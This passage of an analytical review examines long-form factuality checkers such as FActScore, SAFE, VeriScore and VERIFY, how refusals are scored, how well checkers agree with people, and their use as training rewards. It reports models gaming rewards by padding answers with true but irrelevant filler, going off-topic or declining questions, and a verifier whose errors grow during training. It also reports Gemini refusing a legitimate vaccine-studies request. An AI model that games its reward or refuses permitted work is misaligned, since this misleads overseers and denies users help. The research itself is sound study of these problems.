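Leaving refusals out of the average rewards a model for avoiding difficult questions, while counting them as zero rewards it for writing a mostly false biography instead of admitting ignorance. ChatGPT's FActScore falls from 80% for well-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Suppose a model scores 80% on half of its prompts and 16% on the rest, for an average of 48%. If it declines the harder half, its score rises to 80% when refusals are left out and falls to 40% when they count as zero.

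The first problem can be severe. When Amatya and colleagues tested KnowRL's released model on 500 short factual questions, it correctly answered 5.71% of the questions it attempted, compared with 2.00% for the model it was trained from. But it declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

F1@K has the second problem, because an answer with no supported claims scores zero. *Only Say What You Know* tests versions of several models that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K over five prompt sets fell from 61.5 to 24.2, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 67.5 to 44.2. These drops show that the models gave fewer supported facts, but they don't show whether the models declined the right questions.

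An answer can also contain no claims without being a refusal. FAITH's replies to Alpaca-Fact prompts were so short that VeriScore extracted no claims from most of them. Amatya and colleagues gave the replies without claims a precision of zero, which put FAITH's average at 0.101, below the untrained model's 0.618. Leaving those replies out would have raised FAITH's average to 0.781, the highest of any model. The two averages imply that only about 32 of the 248 replies contained claims, so the higher one is weak evidence about the model as a whole.

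If Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had scored Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals on FactBench's Hard tier as zero, its precision there would have been about 66% instead of 73.8%. It would have dropped from second place to last among the four main models, unless the larger Llama also declined more than about 3% of the prompts.

Some of these refusals were better than an answer. When asked to recommend restaurants in the Chinese city of Fuzhou, Gemini asked about cuisine, budget and location, while GPT-4o and both Llama models gave recommendations with made-up or inaccurate details. Other refusals were unhelpful, such as when Gemini declined a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccines because it treated the request as one for medical advice. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues judged about a quarter of Gemini's refusals unjustified and attributed almost half of those to exaggerated concern about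 misinformation.

Neither way of scoring refusals distinguishes the restaurant question from the vaccine question. Another option is to compare models only on prompts that all of them answered, as Amatya and colleagues did when ten of FactGRPO's responses ended before reaching an answer. This works well when there are only a few failures, but if one model often declines difficult prompts, the comparison excludes those prompts for every model.

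### Choosing what to report

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues defend using precision alone. They argue that no single K suits models that differ in how much they write, and that more claims don't necessarily make an answer more useful. For instance, there is no complete list of facts that a good answer to a request for film recommendations should contain. They do acknowledge that the lack of a recall measure is a limitation.

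The main objection to precision is that a model can raise it by saying less. Chen and colleagues point out that an answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect score as an answer with 50, although the longer answer is much harder to write. Stopping early also raises precision because, as Min and colleagues found, the later parts of biographies contain more errors. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, FAITH had the highest precision on biographies but averaged only 0.4 supported claims per answer.

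F1@K prevents this by requiring an answer to be both accurate and reasonably complete, and it gives a single number for ranking models. FAITH came last on F1@K by a wide margin. The weakness of F1@K is K, which Chen and colleagues call "semi-arbitrary". When K is a median, it reflects how much the tested models wrote, which may not be how much a reader needs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that when a question calls for a short answer, F1@K penalizes a concise model if the others add background information.

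Chen and colleagues therefore report precision and the average number of supported claims separately. Compared with Qwen 2.5 32B, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had lower precision (38.3% against 51.4%) but more supported claims per answer (27.3 against 21.9). DeepSeek-R1 had both lower precision (44.7% against 55.0%) and fewer supported claims (27.0 against 30.7) than DeepSeek-V3. A reader who wants detail might still choose QwQ over Qwen, but has no reason on these two measures to choose R1 over V3.

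Reporting two separate numbers doesn't always produce a ranking, however. A reader comparing answers A and B still has to decide whether 17 more supported claims are worth 13 more unsupported ones. In F1@K, the value of K determines that tradeoff.

Both numbers can also improve while answers get worse, because filler counts as supported. In one training run by Chen and colleagues, precision rose from 45.0% to 74.5% and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 38.3, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the trained model had added true but general statements that were less relevant to the question.

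## Which checker agrees with people

When checkers disagree, one way to choose between them is to treat human judgement as the standard for factuality and trust the scores and rankings of the checker that matches it most closely. Developers often defend a new checker this way. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, for example, cite VERIFY's correlation with human annotators as evidence that it improves on FActScore, SAFE and Factcheck-GPT.

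Agreement with people is an imperfect test of a checker. People make mistakes and disagree with each other, which checker agrees with them best depends on how agreement is measured, and a checker can agree with people on most claims and still rank the models wrongly.

### Claims, answers and models

A checker can agree with people on whether a single claim is supported, or on which of two answers or two models is more factual. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, and people find 80 of model A's claims supported and 70 of model B's. Checker X makes 20 mistakes, all by accepting unsupported claims from model B. Checker Y makes 40 mistakes, wrongly accepting 10 claims and wrongly rejecting 10 for each model.

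| Judge | Agreement with people on claims | Model A's precision | Model B's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 80% | 70% |
| Checker X | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Checker Y | 80% | 80% | 70% |

Checker X judges more claims correctly than Checker Y, but it ranks the wrong model first. Its errors all shift one model's score in the same direction, while Checker Y's errors cancel out.

Something similar happened with the small Llama judge that reversed the order of ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues used an F1 score to measure how well different judges found unsupported facts. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's rejections that people confirmed and the share of people's rejections that the judge caught. The table compares Llama with the word-probability test used alone.

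| System being judged | F1, Llama | F1, word test | Score from people | Score from Llama | Score from word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 78.7 | 70.0 | 42.5 | 56.6 | 57.3 |
| ChatGPT | 61.9 | 56.6 | 58.3 | 75.4 | 72.0 |
| PerplexityAI | 51.1 | 51.4 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

Llama was clearly better at finding unsupported facts for two systems and about equal for the third. But only the word test ranked the systems correctly, and it put PerplexityAI just 0.9 points ahead of ChatGPT instead of 13. On InstructGPT and ChatGPT, the word test had a lower F1 than a rule that rejects every fact, which would score 71.4 and 58.3 respectively.

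A checker could match people's judgments on every claim and still rate whole answers differently, because people care more about some claims than others. Ning and colleagues give the example of two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority and its culture. One correctly names the Zhuang but says they number over 18 million, when the figure is over 19 million. The other names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer has one false claim out of four, so both have a precision of 75%, but the second gets the main point wrong.

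Their own metric gives more weight to important claims, and they report a correlation of 0.70 with human judgement (p = 0.036). That correlation and p-value imply about nine data points, probably the nine models they tested. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.07 to 0.93, so we can learn little from this result about how well the metric ranks models.

### Tests by the checkers' own developers

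The developers of FActScore, SAFE and VERIFY each compared their checker with people, but they used different samples and different measures.

| Checker | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | About 500 biographies by three systems | Estimated score within 2 points of the human score for each system |
| SAFE | Facts from FActScore's human-labelled biographies | 72% agreement with crowd workers; SAFE favoured in 76 of 100 sampled disputes |
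| VERIFY | 160 answers by four models, split into 4,467 content units | Highest correlation across answers, but lower accuracy on units than Factcheck-GPT |

FActScore's 2-point figure depends on choosing the best version of the checker for each system. The version that combines Llama with the word test missed the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT, 0.4 for ChatGPT and 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The version that uses ChatGPT as the judge missed by 5.1 points for InstructGPT, 6.8 for ChatGPT and 0.8 for PerplexityAI. No single version stayed within 2 points for all three, so a developer with a new model would need human labels to know which version to trust.

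A checker's average score can also be close to the human one even when many of its verdicts on individual facts are wrong. Labelling facts at random would give every system a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from InstructGPT's human score. Llama with Wikipedia passages was 14.1 points off, although it was much better than random labelling at finding unsupported facts.

The two best versions both ranked the three systems correctly, but a random order would be correct one time in six. Min and colleagues also ran both versions on biographies written by 12 models and by people, and the two versions' scores correlated at 0.99. Nobody labelled those biographies by hand, so the correlation doesn't show that either version agrees with people.

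SAFE's results cast doubt on human judgement as the standard. Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of facts. They then checked 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. If SAFE and the crowd workers were right wherever they agreed, SAFE would be right on about 93% of all facts and the crowd workers on at most 79%. Most of the 28% disagreement would then come from the crowd workers' errors.

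This result calls for caution because the researchers who settled the disputes had developed SAFE, and with only 100 cases the true share could be anywhere from about 67% to 84%. The crowd workers had also judged the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web, so some of the verdicts counted as their errors may have been correct according to Wikipedia. In the later comparison on 786 biography facts, SAFE matched the human majority 84% of the time, so its agreement with people depends on who judges the facts and which facts they judge.

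Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, who developed VERIFY, compared four checkers on the same material. They took four models' answers to 40 FactBench prompts and used VERIFY to split them into content units. They hired three annotators, two of whom judged each answer. The annotators first decided whether each unit was verifiable and made sense on its own, and only the 83% of units that both annotators approved went to the checkers. The annotators also searched the web and labelled each unit "factual" or "other", which covers both false and undecidable statements.

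This design compares the checkers fairly on judging claims, but it leaves out their own extraction methods. For example, FActScore didn't split answers into atomic facts, and Factcheck-GPT didn't judge the coarse claims it normally produces. The study therefore can't show which complete checker agrees best with people.

No single checker was best at judging claims either. Factcheck-GPT was generally more accurate, with 84.6% precision on factual units compared with 75.1% for VERIFY. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to Factcheck-GPT's use of its own knowledge when a search fails. That would better explain why it accepts more units than why it is more often right about the units it accepts.

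VERIFY had the highest correlation with people across answers, which is the measure the researchers consider better. VERIFY and Factcheck-GPT were about equal on factual units, so VERIFY's advantage came from the "other" category. A unit counted as factual only if both annotators said so, and the roughly 14% on which they disagreed went into "other". This rule favours VERIFY because it is the stricter checker.

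Correlation also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount, so VERIFY's higher correlation doesn't show that its FactBench scores are more accurate than Factcheck-GPT's, which are 10 to 15 points higher on the Hard tier.

### An outside audit of VeriScore

VeriScore's developers had people compare its claim lists with SAFE's. A separate team, Amatya and colleagues, carried out the most detailed test of its verdicts, an October 2026 audit of 300 claims. They took 200 claims from biographies and 100 from answers to Alpaca-Fact prompts, at most one per answer. VeriScore had accepted about half of the claims and rejected about half.

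For each claim, the two annotators read the prompt, the original sentence with its neighbours, and up to ten search results. They had to rely on this evidence rather than their own knowledge. They could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell", and the last two both counted as unsupported in the comparison.

VeriScore agreed with the annotators on 84% of the 203 claims that both annotators labeled the same way. About 28 of its roughly 32 errors were supported claims that it rejected, so the annotators confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

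The 84% applies only to this sample, because VeriScore's accuracy depends on the share of claims it accepts. It accepted about 43% of the claims in the untrained model's biographies and 68% in its Alpaca-Fact answers. If the audit's error rates held in both cases, VeriScore would agree with people on about 79% of the biography claims and 87% of the Alpaca-Fact claims. People would find about 62% of the biography claims supported, 18 points more than VeriScore did, and 77% of the Alpaca-Fact claims, 9 points more. These estimates are rough because the error rates exclude claims the annotators disagreed about.

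The two annotators agreed on only 78% of the 261 claims that both had labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, so it agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

This limits what a comparison with people can show. Suppose two annotators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If they agree on 78% of claims, each is right about 87% of the time, since 0.87² + 0.13² is roughly 0.78. A perfect checker would therefore agree with either annotator on only about 87% of claims. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 92% for VERIFY, whose annotators agreed on 86% of labels, and 95% for FActScore, whose annotators agreed on about 91%.

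Using only the claims on which both annotators agree raises the ceiling to about 98%, but it also removes difficult claims. In the audit, most of the removed claims were ones VeriScore had rejected. About 80 of the roughly 150 rejected claims remained, compared with about 120 of the accepted ones. The 84% figure therefore excludes many of the claims where VeriScore's strictness matters most.

### Planting known errors

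Researchers can avoid relying on human verdicts by starting with a correct answer and adding errors themselves. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, using reference answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google. A language model first paraphrased each answer, then changed more and more of its facts, producing five versions that ranged from fully correct to mostly wrong.

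In one example, the correct version says that Congress adopted the Declaration of Independence on July 4, 1776. The next version changes the day to August 5, and the one after that also changes the year to 1781. In the last version, the colonies escape Spanish rule instead of British rule. A good metric should give each version a lower score than the one before.

The researchers tested a metric from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The metric splits the answer and the reference into claims and compares the two lists. They also tested a cheaper version of this method and six language models that each read the answer and reference and gave a single score.

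| Method | Size of Kendall's tau with the number of planted errors |
|---|---|
| RAGAS | 0.95 |
| Cheaper version, with either of two language models | 0.94 and 0.96 |
| Single score from a language model | 0.70 to 0.86 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.95 would mean that a metric put about one in 40 pairs of versions in the wrong order, and a tau of 0.70 about one in seven. Splitting an answer into claims therefore seems to help a metric detect small differences in factuality. The size of the language model mattered much less.

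Gharsallah and colleagues did not test FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore or VERIFY, and the task they set was easier than the one these four perform. They gave every metric a correct reference answer, so none had to search for evidence. They also compared only versions of the same answer with nearly the same wording, which removes the differences in style that bias verifiers against some models. A method could therefore do very well on this test and still rank two models wrongly.

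To check the planted errors, two evaluators compared the machine-made versions with versions written by an expert and had no clear preference in 82.5% of 80 pairs. However, their ratings agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.11. Some changes also missed the main point of the answer. The researchers did not test rewording that keeps the facts the same, so the study doesn't show whether padding could raise a score.

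### Newer checkers on the same human labels

Two papers from 2026 compare several checkers using FaStFact-Bench, a collection of long answers with claims that people extracted and labelled. *ElementCheck* traces these claims back to the sentences they came from, which gives 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 answers. A checker's overall score is its coverage (the share of sentences that receive a verdict) multiplied by its balanced accuracy on those sentences, where guessing would give 50%.

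These percentages are averages over this set and two smaller sets of scientific answers. VeriFastScore runs on its own trained model, and the others run on GPT-4o-mini.

| Checker | Coverage | Balanced accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.4 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| VeriFastScore | 87.9 | 58.4 | 51.3 |
| VeriScore | 73.5 | 64.5 | 47.4 |
| FaStFact | 44.1 | 59.1 | 26.1 |
| ElementCheck | 80.9 | 64.8 | 52.4 |

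Among the four older checkers, SAFE has the lowest balanced accuracy but the highest overall score. It gives a verdict on nearly every sentence, but its verdicts are only slightly better than guesses. Whether SAFE or VeriScore agrees better with people depends on how much a missing verdict counts against a checker.

The language model also affects the overall score, as it did coverage. VeriScore scored higher than FaStFact with three of the five models tested, while FaStFact scored higher with the other two, including GPT-5.1, where it led by 46.2 to 35.6.

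ElementCheck, the developers' own method, has the highest overall score with every language model. But on 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VeriScore and FaStFact all covered, its balanced accuracy (73.8%) was not significantly different from VeriScore's (74.4%). ElementCheck did better than VeriScore when the checkers also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from inconclusive ones (57.1% against 51.8%).

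One of the paper's experiments shows why simple agreement rates can mislead. A version of ElementCheck without its second round of checking was right on 79% of sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. About 80% of the sentences were supported, so accepting every sentence would have been about as accurate. With the second round, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, but ElementCheck caught 52% of the unsupported sentences. SAFE's 72% and VeriScore's 84% can therefore be compared only if the samples contain similar shares of unsupported claims.

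*EAVer* uses the same human annotations but scores single claims instead of sentences, and it finds SAFE slightly ahead of VeriScore. SAFE scores 62.1 and VeriScore 60.9 on its main measure, macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. In *ElementCheck*, whereas, VeriScore's balanced accuracy is at least 10 points higher than SAFE's on every part of FaStFact-Bench. The two papers use different measures and ways of matching claims, and they may also have used different language models.

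The *EAVer* results also conflict with the October audit. In *EAVer*, VeriScore accepted 50% of the claims people labelled unsupported, whereas the audit's figures imply that it accepted only about 7% of such claims. VeriScore therefore looks too lenient in *EAVer* and too strict in the audit.

The studies may conflict partly because they chose their claims differently. The audit used VeriScore's own claims, and its annotators read the kind of search results VeriScore uses. *EAVer* matched each checker's claims to human-written ones by similarity of wording. This could pair two claims that differ only in a date, so a correct verdict on one would look like an error on the other.

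### Agreement with an older checker

For some newer checkers, the high agreement reported is with another checker instead of with people. Rajendhran and colleagues found that VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 across answers and 0.94 across models, which shows that it is a good substitute for VeriScore. GPT-4o reached a correlation of only 0.33 when given the same kind of evidence and three worked examples. But a high correlation with VeriScore doesn't show that a checker agrees with people, because an exact copy of VeriScore would correlate perfectly with it and repeat all of its mistakes.

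VeriFastScore can be more accurate than VeriScore when the two disagree. One answer said that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriFastScore extracted that claim and accepted it, while VeriScore extracted "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and rejected it. VeriFastScore was closer to the text, but the comparison would count this as a failure to match VeriScore.

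The first author also reviewed 401 of VeriFastScore's claims from 21 answers by hand, and judged 8.5% of the verdicts wrong given the evidence. About three quarters of these errors were unsupported claims that VeriFastScore had accepted. VeriFastScore disagreed with VeriScore more than twice as often, on about 21% of the claims both extracted. The samples and evidence differ, but the gap suggests that many of the disagreements were not VeriFastScore's mistakes. The 8.5% excludes claims VeriFastScore failed to extract, a problem in 29% of the answers. In half of those answers, it extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

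VeriScore doesn't reliably agree with its own earlier labels either. *EAVer* also tests checkers on the VeriFastScore dataset, whose labels come from VeriScore. In that test, VeriScore accepted 55% of the claims it had earlier labelled unsupported and had a macro-F1 of 63.4, while VeriFastScore, a copy of VeriScore, scored 70.6. Differences in the language model, the search results or the matching of claims may explain the disagreement.

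## What a training reward needs beyond a good ranking

If checkers disagree about which models are the most factual, using one of them as a training reward looks risky. The argument runs as follows:

1. Checkers put the same outputs in different orders.
2. Training makes a model more likely to write whatever its checker scores higher.
3. So a gain under one checker need not be a gain under another.

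Disagreement between two checkers shows only that gains from training on one may not carry over to the other. If they disagree about a tenth of all pairs of answers, training on one could still raise both scores because they agree about the rest. Showing that gains are unlikely to carry over requires evidence that the checkers disagree about the particular answers that training compares.

The rankings on FactBench compare different models' average scores, so they don't provide that evidence. Online training compares several answers that one model wrote to the same prompt. Suppose two checkers give identical scores, except that one takes 10 points off every answer by a Llama model, perhaps because of its writing style. The checkers may rank Llama and GPT-4o differently, but they put Llama's own answers in the same order, so training Llama on either would have the same effect.

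Averages can also hide disagreement between checkers. If one checker scores two answers to a prompt 0.9 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.7 and 0.9, the model averages 0.8 under both, but training would favor the first answer with one checker and the second with the other.

Correlations across answers have a similar problem. VeriFastScore's scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, but some prompts are much harder than others, and any two checkers will tend to give lower scores to answers to the harder prompts. If these differences between prompts accounted for 80% of the variation in each checker's scores, the correlation would be 0.80 even if the checkers agreed only by chance about which answer to a given prompt was better.

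### When a difference in level is harmless

Online training often uses the group-relative advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the mean reward of all the answers sampled for the same prompt. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Chen and colleagues sample four answers per prompt.

If a checker adds 0.3 to every score, the mean also rises by 0.3 and no advantage changes. The added amount can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for every answer to the same prompt. The 30-point gap between FActScore and Factcheck-GPT could therefore be harmless in training.

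Some versions, including the one in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Multiplying every score by the same positive number then doesn't change the advantages either.

The level of the scores does matter when the reward includes fixed amounts that don't depend on the checker's strictness. The training method KnowRL gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. If a model has probability p of being correct, its average reward for answering is 3p − 1. As Amatya and colleagues point out, declining gives a higher reward whenever p is below two thirds. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, but the checker wrongly rejects a fifth of its correct answers. The model then appears to be right only 60% of the time, so training favours declining.

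### Three answers to one prompt

As before, answer A has 9 of 10 claims supported, and answer B has 26 of 40. Answer C repeats A and adds 10 filler claims. The table shows each answer's score, followed by its advantage.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, crediting filler | 0.90 (+0.07) | 0.65 (−0.18) | 0.95 (+0.12) |
| Precision, dropping filler | 0.90 (+0.08) | 0.65 (−0.17) | 0.90 (+0.08) |
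| Precision, counting filler as unsupported | 0.90 (+0.23) | 0.65 (−0.02) | 0.45 (−0.22) |
| F1@20, crediting filler | 0.60 (−0.18) | 0.79 (+0.01) | 0.95 (+0.17) |

Training on the first reward reinforces C more than A, so the model learns to add filler. Training on the third discourages C. Training on F1@20 reinforces C the most and discourages A, which has the same relevant claims as C without the filler.

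A change in one answer's score also changes the other answers' advantages. B's precision is 0.65 in each of the first three rows, but its advantage ranges from −0.18 to −0.02 because C's score changes the mean.

The three answers average 0.83 when the checker credits filler and 0.67 when it counts filler as unsupported. A checker that credited filler but took 0.17 off every answer would also average 0.67, but its advantages would match those in the first row. A table of model averages would show the same 17-point gap in both cases, even though only counting filler as unsupported changes what the model learns.

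### Scores that are far enough apart

A model can learn slowly from a reward that ranks every answer correctly if the scores are nearly equal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with reward models, which score answers according to learned preferences. It distinguishes a reward's accuracy, the share of answer pairs it orders correctly, from its variance, which measures how widely it spreads the scores of answers that the model being trained is likely to write.

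As the reward variance shrinks, the training time needed for a given improvement provably grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this lower bound tenfold.

They also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, using another reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. All the rewards were on the same scale. These are three of them:

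| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Correct order, scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward improved the model more slowly than less accurate ones. Across six rewards, excluding the stand-in, true improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The negative correlation depends heavily on the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to make this point. Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where a flawed reward can eventually make the model worse.

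This problem could arise with a factuality checker if a strong model's answers all have a precision near 1, or with an all-or-nothing reward if the model is weaker. If each of an answer's 30 claims has an independent 90% chance of being correct, only 4% of answers are free of errors. In about 84% of groups of four, every answer would score zero and the model would learn nothing.

### Few cheap ways to raise the score

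Training reinforces anything that raises the score, so with a good reward, few things raise the score more easily than getting more facts right. One shortcut is to say less, which can raise precision. Another is to add filler, which requires no knowledge of the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes is, a model in an early experiment by Chen and colleagues replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

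Their main reward is S/(T + 1), plus a bonus of 0.1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. Answer A would earn 9/11, or 0.82, without the bonus and 0.92 with it. Amatya and colleagues list off-topic answers that earned as much from the first term alone. When they asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, their model described the Shaolin Temple in China, and the answer scored 0.84. The answer about garden designers in general instead of Diego Suarez scored 0.93. The bonus is too small to make up for differences like these.

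More accurate verdicts would not remove this shortcut, because the statements about the temple and about garden design may well be true but still should not earn credit.

### Answers unlike those already tested

Developers usually test a checker on answers from existing models, but training changes the answers a model gives and selects for the checker's mistakes. If four answers are equally factual and the checker wrongly accepts a claim in one of them, that answer gets the highest reward.

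Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this develops. Their rewards came from rubrics, which list the criteria for a good answer to each prompt. A language model called the verifier decided which criteria an answer met. They trained one model on medical questions and another on science questions, each once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. A panel of three stronger models checked the verifiers' verdicts but was not used in training.

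On the starting model's answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the verifier had newly credited but all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier | Medical, newly credited but rejected | Science, newly credited but rejected |
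|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The verifier was right about 80% of the time at the start, but by the end it was wrong about most of the medical criteria it newly credited. Its scores kept rising throughout, so they did not reveal these errors.

Even the strong verifier didn't guarantee better answers. On medical prompts, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers 86% of the time. Judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers 78% of the time, and found the trained model's more complete but less correct and less relevant. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. A checker that credits every supported claim similarly favors answers that include more.

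These experiments used rubrics instead of factuality checkers, so the percentages may not transfer. Razin and colleagues also found that accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading. In their table, the reward that was 76% accurate on other models' answers was only 59% accurate on answers from the model it was training.

### Low noise between runs

Random errors in individual scores largely cancel out when a leaderboard averages over hundreds of prompts, but not when training compares a handful of answers to the same prompt.

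Amatya and colleagues ran SAFE twice on the same 64 prompts, which gives a rough estimate of this noise. The 95% interval for the difference between the runs was −2.1 to 5.0 points. If both runs scored the same answers and the interval is based on the score differences for each prompt, noise alone gives a single answer's score a standard deviation of about 10 points. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces that to less than half a point. But if one answer is truly 5 points better than another, a checker this noisy would put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time.

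Random noise mostly slows training down, because over many prompts it favours no particular kind of answer. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores makes the problem worse, because a meaningless difference can then have as much influence as a large real one. If three answers score 0.70 and the fourth scores 0.71, the fourth gets the same advantage as an answer that scores 0.90 when the other three score 0.20.

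Noise also affects offline training, which often picks the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers. If ten equally good answers are scored with noise that has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest and lowest scores will differ by about 31 points on average. Requiring a gap of at least 10 points would filter out almost none of these false differences.

### Speed

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, published in September 2025, gives the most detailed figures on resource use. It compares FActScore and VeriScore with its own reward, which needs no searches during training. Both checkers used the same 14-billion-parameter model on two H100 GPUs. The table gives averages for 50 answers.

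| Cost per answer | FActScore | VeriScore | The developers' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, one operation after another | 198 s | 235 s | 57 s |
| Time, operations in parallel | 10.6 s | 10.9 s | 2.0 s |
| Searches | 52 | 33 | 0 |
| Input tokens (word fragments read) | 55,700 | 335,900 | 1,500 |
| Output tokens | 5,700 | 3,400 | 860 |

VeriScore makes fewer searches than FActScore, but its language model processes six times as much text. The developers trained on 512 answers per step, eight for each of 64 prompts. At the rates in the table, scoring one step with VeriScore would take about 16,700 searches and 172 million input tokens.

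With FActScore as the reward, a training step took 1,141 seconds, of which scoring took 1,056 and writing the answers took 35. A step with the developers' own reward took 212 seconds, so 100 steps took about 6 hours instead of 32. Their method also needs about 20 hours of preparation, so its total elapsed time is lower only for runs longer than about 78 steps.

More hardware can reduce scoring time. Chen and colleagues ran their five-second version of VeriScore on 32 H100 GPUs, and used another 40 for training and generating answers. A simpler checker, such as VeriFastScore, can also reduce it. Rajendhran and colleagues measured an average of 23 seconds per answer for VeriFastScore, compared with 104 for VeriScore.

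Faster checking can leave less evidence to check claims against, though. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) avoid searching during training by collecting up to ten web pages for each prompt beforehand. They find these pages by searching with an existing answer to the prompt, so if the model later makes a claim that answer didn't cover, the saved pages may contain nothing about it.

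### When a biased checker is good enough

An imperfect checker can be more useful as a training reward than its error rate suggests. As with rankings of models, errors don't change the expected order of answers to a prompt if they occur at the same rate in every answer. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 30% of supported claims and wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported ones. Three answers with true precisions of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 would then have expected scores of 0.64, 0.58 and 0.52. The advantages of the top and bottom answers would shrink from ±0.10 to ±0.06, but if training divides advantages by their standard deviation, the resulting values would be the same as with a perfect checker.

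Shared error rates are also more plausible in training than on a leaderboard. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so a verifier that scores that model's writing style too low does so for every answer. The answers are also about the same subject, so if the web has little information about an obscure person, they all score lower. On this view, many of the biases that distort comparisons between models would cancel out in training.

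This defence doesn't cover errors that depend on what an answer contains. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested a version of VeriScore that rewards the share of claims the evidence doesn't contradict. If all the retrieved pages are irrelevant, every answer gets the same reward, so failed searches do no harm. The model still exploited this reward by writing correct but less relevant statements. The change removed an error that all the answers shared, but filler raises the scores of only the answers that contain it.

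Such differences within a group may be common. Amatya and colleagues found that each model that wrote full-length answers included filler in roughly 36% to 46% of its biographies. If each answer had an independent 40% chance of containing filler, about 84% of groups of four would include some answers with filler and some without. The real share is probably lower, because filler is likely concentrated in answers about obscure people.

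A test of how far checkers share errors would need several answers from one model to each prompt, all scored by every checker. Subtracting a checker's mean score for the prompt from each of its scores gives the group-relative advantages. The correlation between two checkers' advantages would show how far they push training in the same direction. Scoring each answer twice with each checker would separate real disagreement between checkers from noise in their scores.

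People would also need to label the claims for support and relevance, to show which checker was right. Labeling eight answers to each of 200 prompts would cost about $6,400 at the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid. The sample should include answers from before, during and after training, since errors that the answers share at the start may not be shared later. If the checkers' advantages agreed closely at every stage, their different scores and model rankings would matter little for training. If the advantages diverged as answers grew longer or gained filler, a model could raise one checker's score without raising the other's.

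## What happened when these metrics were used as rewards

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues first released a method for training a model online with VeriScore's verdicts. Amatya and colleagues later called it FactGRPO. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, the reward is

reward = S/(T + 1) + a × log(1 + S) + b × R

where R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer that doesn't separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format scores −1 instead.

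The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second rewards detail, because precision alone favors short answers. It is logarithmic, so each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. The third term is there because a precise, detailed answer can still be useless. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

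The main model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used b = 0.1 and a = 0, which removed the detail term. The first term still slightly favours longer answers. At 70% precision, it gives 0.64 to an answer with 10 claims and 0.68 to one with 40.

Different models did the scoring in training and testing. In training, the original 8-billion-parameter model judged relevance, and Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified the claims. In testing, GPT-4o judged relevance, and VeriScore's own small fine-tuned models checked the claims. This guards against gains that depend on one model's quirks, but it is weaker than a test with a checker kept out of training altogether, because both scoring setups follow VeriScore's steps and give credit for filler.

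### The published gains

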